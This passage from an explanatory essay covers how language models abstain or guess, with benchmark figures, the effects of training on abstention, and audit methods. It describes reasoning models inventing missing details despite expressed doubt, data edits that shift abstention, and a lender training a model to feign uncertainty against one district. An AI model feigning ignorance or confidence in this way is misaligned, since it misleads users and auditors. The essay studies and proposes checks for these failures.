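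The benefit depends heavily on the mix of mistakes. If 270 of the 300 mistakes were weakly linked, the error rate among answers would fall to about 12%. If 270 were association errors, the rate would be 29%, barely better than with no refusals. A company therefore can't predict the benefit without a sample of the model's mistakes on its own customers' questions.

### Bigger models and longer reasoning

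These refusal rates come from one fairly small model. A larger one might do better, though *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found little sign that larger models handle unanswerable questions better. It tested 20 language models on 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 such questions, alongside answerable ones.

The questions cover the six reasons to abstain listed earlier. In a question with missing context, for example, a user might ask how much prednisone to give a dog when the prescription is 5 mg per kilogram. A useful reply would be to ask for the dog's weight.

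The models' abstention rates ranged from almost perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to almost zero on a set of medical questions. GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 32B did best on average. Among Llama models with 8 to 405 billion parameters, size made almost no difference to the average.

More accurate models weren't reliably better at abstaining either. They tended to abstain more on mathematics problems with missing context but less on questions whose answers had changed since training, perhaps because they had learned more of the outdated answers.

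Kirichenko and colleagues found that training models to reason made abstention worse. Abstention was 24% lower on average in two reasoning models than in the ordinary models they came from, and it dropped even in mathematics and science, the main subjects of the reasoning training. The reasoning models often invented details missing from the question and gave a definite answer, although their written reasoning had expressed uncertainty. Allowing longer reasoning increased accuracy but generally reduced abstention further.

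Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, whose developers released a copy of the model after each stage of training. The last stage, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, reduced abstention. This supports the latent-awareness view's claim that training on solvable tasks teaches models to answer even when they should abstain. The payphone experiment showed that a little further training can restore some of the lost abstention, at least in small models.

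The main measure in these tests was the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained, so a model that always abstained would have scored 100%. This probably didn't distort the results much, because most abstentions were appropriate. The small language model that judged the replies may also have introduced errors, since it matched human labels on only 88% of a sample. The tests also covered only models from early 2025 or before.

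### How often current models guess

More recent figures come from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that evaluates AI models, introduced it partly because ordinary grading encourages guessing. In October 2026, the company removed questions that had become too easy or were public, added new ones and corrected faulty ones (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The test now has 3,000 questions, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

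Artificial Analysis' "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model answered wrongly out of all those it did not answer correctly, including those it declined. It is easier to think of as a guessing rate. The company's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

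A low guessing rate alone does not prove honest abstention, because a model can lower it by declining questions at random. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and declines 20. Its guessing rate is 20 out of 40, or 50%. If it also declines a random half of the questions it answered, it gets 30 right and 10 wrong, and declines 60. The guessing rate falls to 10 out of 70, or 14%, although a quarter of its answers are still wrong and it is no better at recognising its mistakes.

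MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, may be an extreme case. It had the lowest rate, 1%, when Artificial Analysis compared models on the earlier version of the test. Such a small model probably knows few of the answers, so it can get this rate only by declining nearly all the other questions.

The published scores allow an estimate of how often the larger models answered. Artificial Analysis explains that the overall AA-Omniscience score rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and has no penalty for declining. Since a score of zero means equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the score is roughly the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. Opus 5.5's score of 48 and guessing rate of 50% imply that it got about 65% of the questions right.

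| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% |

Argon must have some ability to tell which questions it would get wrong. If it had declined questions at random, it would also have got about 96% of those right, so it would have known the answers to nearly the whole test. No model scored above 67% on the earlier version.

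However, these figures don't show how many right answers Argon gave up. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Argon's accuracy on the earlier version of the test was 50%, five points lower than Google's older Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Argon may have less factual knowledge, or it may decline some questions that the older model answered correctly, sometimes by luck. Researchers could check by requiring Argon to answer the questions it declined and counting how many it gets right.

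Which model is preferable depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalised. If each wrong answer loses one point, Opus scores 48 and Argon 46. If each loses three, Opus would score about 13 and Argon about 42, assuming neither changed its behaviour. A company that wanted to defer doubtful questions would probably prefer Argon, but someone else would have to answer half the questions.

The guessing rate also affects the company's main ranking of models, the Intelligence Index, which gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% and one minus the guessing rate a weight of 5%. For a model that gets 60% right, gets 20% wrong and declines 20%, answering one more question raises the combined score only if its chance of being right is above about 77%. Kalai and colleagues asked for this sort of change.

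### Abstention after further training

Even if a model abstains honestly when a company adopts it, later training can change this. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the guessing rate at maximum effort fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose modestly. On the updated test, GPT-6.2 Astra was better overall than GPT-6 Astra but guessed more often when it didn't know the answer (59% versus 50%). These comparisons are between released models, so they don't show which part of the training made the difference.

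Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *SEAT*, studied one likely cause more directly by teaching new facts to two models that already abstained on unfamiliar questions. The training data for one of them, Llama 3 8B, ended before Cardinal Kevin Farrell announced the death of Pope Francis on 21 April 2025. When asked about the announcement, the model at first replied that it was not aware of any death announced by Farrell on that date. After learning an unrelated set of synthetic facts, it answered that a 14-year-old boy had died.

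In another experiment, the new facts came from news stories published in the first half of 2025. The table shows how often people judged that the trained models properly admitted ignorance on a separate set of questions the models were not expected to be able to answer.

| Method of teaching the news facts | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting all parameters | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LoRA (adjusting a small added set) | 0.0% | 5.8% |
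| R-Tuning | 0.0% | 6.8% |
| Mixing in other data | 65.4% | 78.0% |
| SEAT | 97.7% | 100.0% |

All five methods taught the new facts almost perfectly, so a developer who tested only those facts would miss the damage. Becker and colleagues' biography experiment had a similar result, with refusals becoming rare after training on unfamiliar claims. In both cases, training taught the models to give definite answers to questions that the original model couldn't have answered.

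SEAT limits the damage in two ways. It freezes most of the parameters, chosen at random, so the model can change less. It also makes a copy of each training example with the subject's name replaced by an invented one, and adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

L = L_facts + γ · KL(p_original ‖ p_trained)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' responses to the invented names, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. If the model learns that a real politician resigned in March, the penalty discourages it from generating the same claim about an invented one.

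This use of invented names is promising but limited. The training teaches the model to keep responding to unfamiliar names as it did before, rather than to abstain, so a model that guessed about invented people from the start would presumably keep guessing. The models were also tested on questions they weren't expected to be able to answer, so these results don't show whether SEAT preserves doubt about a false belief on a familiar subject.

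Teaching a model new facts may damage the internal signal itself. When Shen and colleagues plotted Llama's internal activity, questions about familiar facts were clearly separated from questions about fictional people and things. After ordinary training on new facts, the two groups overlapped. In the payphone experiment, by contrast, a probe could still identify unanswerable mathematics problems after training. But a plot shows only a few dimensions of a model's internal state, so a probe might still have found a difference in the others.

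The answers in a small share of the training data can also affect whether a model abstains. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used influence functions, which estimate how slightly increasing a training example's weight would change a model's behaviour. They selected the 2.5% of the data with the largest estimated effects on abstention, then trained four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on altered versions of the data.

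Replacing the answers in these examples with abstentions made the models abstain on more unanswerable questions, and replacing the answers with definite ones made them abstain on fewer. Both changes had larger and more lasting effects than the same changes to randomly chosen examples. Deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight had only weak and inconsistent effects.

One of the selected questions asked for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the original answer declined because she is fictional. Another asked whether two pieces of music were similar "or not something you know", and the original answer compared them anyway. To protect abstention, developers may therefore do better to correct answers like the second than to delete them.

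Luo and colleagues' results suggest that anyone who can edit one in forty training examples can make a model abstain noticeably more or less. They altered examples in groups, so their results don't show that any single example has a noticeable effect. Their main measure covered only unanswerable questions, so it doesn't show how often the altered models declined questions they could have answered.

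### Manufactured uncertainty

A developer could also use such training to make a model look unsure when it isn't. Outlier exposure lowers confidence on whatever examples the developer puts in the outlier collection, which don't have to be nonsense. Vasisht and colleagues' experiments with refusing harmless topics showed that something similar can be done to language models.

Suppose a lender's model predicts loan repayment with 95% accuracy for applicants from a certain district. The lender would rather not serve the district but doesn't want to reject these applicants openly. It could train the model to give only 60% probability to whichever outcome the model already thinks more likely for each of them. The model's predictions stay the same, so its accuracy is still 95%. But if the lender sends every case below 80% confidence to a slow manual review, all of the district's applicants have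 to wait, supposedly because the model is unsure about them.

An overall calibration check could easily miss this. If the district supplies 5% of the applications, lowering confidence there by 35 points reduces the average by less than 2 points. Checking the district separately would reveal the problem. Out of 200 past applications from the district with known outcomes, a calibrated model with 60% confidence should get 120 right, give or take about 14, while this one would get about 190 right.

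The auditor needs true outcomes for the affected group and has to know which groups to check. The lender also mustn't be able to submit a different model for the audit from the one it uses. The equivalent check for a language model is to require it to answer questions on which it claimed ignorance. If most of the answers are right, the claimed ignorance was false, or at least greatly exaggerated. A company may have good reasons to keep its chatbot off certain topics, but the chatbot should then say it isn't allowed to answer, rather than that it doesn't know.

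Not all misplaced doubt is deliberate. The same check would also detect the excessive doubt that a strong confidence penalty can produce.

### Adding information from outside the model

Training on nonsense gives a deferral system no information about the model's ordinary mistakes, so the system has to get that information elsewhere. The main alternative sources provide different kinds of information.

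| Remedy | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Separate selector | A record of which answers were wrong | Thresholds can fail on new subjects |
| Retrieval | Evidence that doesn't depend on the model's memory | Documents may be missing or wrong |
| Audit on known mistakes | A warning when abstention stops working | Doesn't prevent mistakes by itself |

A separate selector, like the one Terven and colleagues trained, can learn from association errors as well as weakly linked ones. Teaching the answering model new facts doesn't change the selector. But the answering model may then make different mistakes, so the selector still needs new labels from time to time.

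Retrieval means finding relevant documents and checking the answer against them. It is the most natural remedy for association errors, because a reliable biography gives Obama's birthplace as Honolulu however strongly the model associates him with Chicago. It works less well when the documents contain the same mistake as the model's answer. For example, a search for the Romanian fish-soup festival could have found the travel agencies' false advertisements.

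In the earlier example, suppose a check against documents flags 70% of mistakes of either kind and wrongly flags 5% of right answers. If this check replaced the trained refusals, the system would defer 245 questions rather than 372, and about 12% of the remaining answers would be wrong rather than 21%. The check's rates are invented too, but they illustrate how much a system can gain from a signal that doesn't depend on how familiar the subject is.

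An audit is useful with any of these systems. As in the test proposed earlier, the company pairs questions the model is known to get wrong with equally familiar ones it gets right, and checks whether the model declines the first group more often. With 200 questions in each group, a drop from 60% to 30% in the share of the first group that the model declines would be far too large to be due to chance.

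The company should repeat the audit after every update and keep the questions out of the training data. It should also ask each question again without the option to decline, because the updated model may have learned some answers and started getting others wrong.
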